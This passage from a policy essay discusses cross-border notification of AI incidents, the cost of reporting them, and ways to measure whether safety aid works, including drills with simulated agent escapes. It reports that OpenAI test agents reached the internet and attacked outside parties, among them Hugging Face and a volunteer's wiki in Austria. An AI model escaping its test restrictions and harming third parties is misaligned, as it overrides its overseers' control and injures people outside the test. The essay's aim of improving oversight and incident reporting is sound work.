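The rule on near misses might have helped at Hugging Face. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet, so a notice would have gone out by about June 9, a month before the attack. The notice couldn't have included the target, and other companies might have ignored it. But it would have given somebody outside OpenAI a reason to ask whether the tests should continue.

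The known foreign victims of 2026 are outside the United States and China, so a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia or the volunteer in Austria whose wiki OpenAI's agents overran. The network is better suited to run the notification scheme because it already includes Australia and the European Union, though its members would have to take on a task that has little to do with measurement. China could take part in the notifications without joining the network.

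Labs may not want to report safety failures. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that reporting failures makes everyone safer, but the company that reports bears the cost and may show attackers where it is weak. Keeping initial reports confidential would reduce both problems, and penalties for hiding incidents would also help. If reporting an incident costs a lab $5 million in lost business, and a hidden incident has a one-in-five chance of coming to light and causing the same loss, the additional penalty for hiding it must exceed $20 million to make hiding cost more than reporting on average.

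Too many reports could also overwhelm the contact points. At two hours each, a thousand reports a year would occupy about one full-time employee. A rich country could easily absorb this work, and a donor could easily pay for the post in a poor country.

### What would count as evidence

Donors can count the people they have trained and the tests they have translated, but neither number measures whether anyone is safer. Serious accidents are too rare to be a useful measure, as was also true of the nuclear safety aid after Chernobyl, so evaluators would have to track more frequent events. They could measure how many agents get past their restrictions per thousand test runs, how long labs take to notice, and how long victims wait to be told.

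Even these figures can mislead, because a lab that improves its monitoring will find more incidents and may seem to have become more careless. Drills avoid this problem because the testers know how many faults they planted. Suppose a lab's staff catch 8 of 20 simulated escapes before training and 16 of a different 20 afterwards. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. To check whether the staff would have improved anyway, a donor helping several labs could choose at random which to train first and compare them with those still waiting.

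The network's joint tests offer some evidence that the institutes got better at testing agents, but not that risk fell. Seah and colleagues changed their procedure because of problems in the second test. For example, they hid the AI graders' marks from the human reviewers and used two graders instead of one. The institutes did not track whether any lab later had fewer accidents, which was not the purpose of the exercise.

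The UN panel found almost no research that evaluates AI over long periods, according to IDinsight. The closest evidence that advice from abroad can change an institution comes from the nuclear industry, where Lithuania's regulator grew confident enough to keep a reactor offline.

A first test for AI would cost very little. The network could send each member's contact point a mock warning on a Sunday, without notice, and time the reply. It could then train half of the contact points that replied slowly and repeat the exercise six months later.
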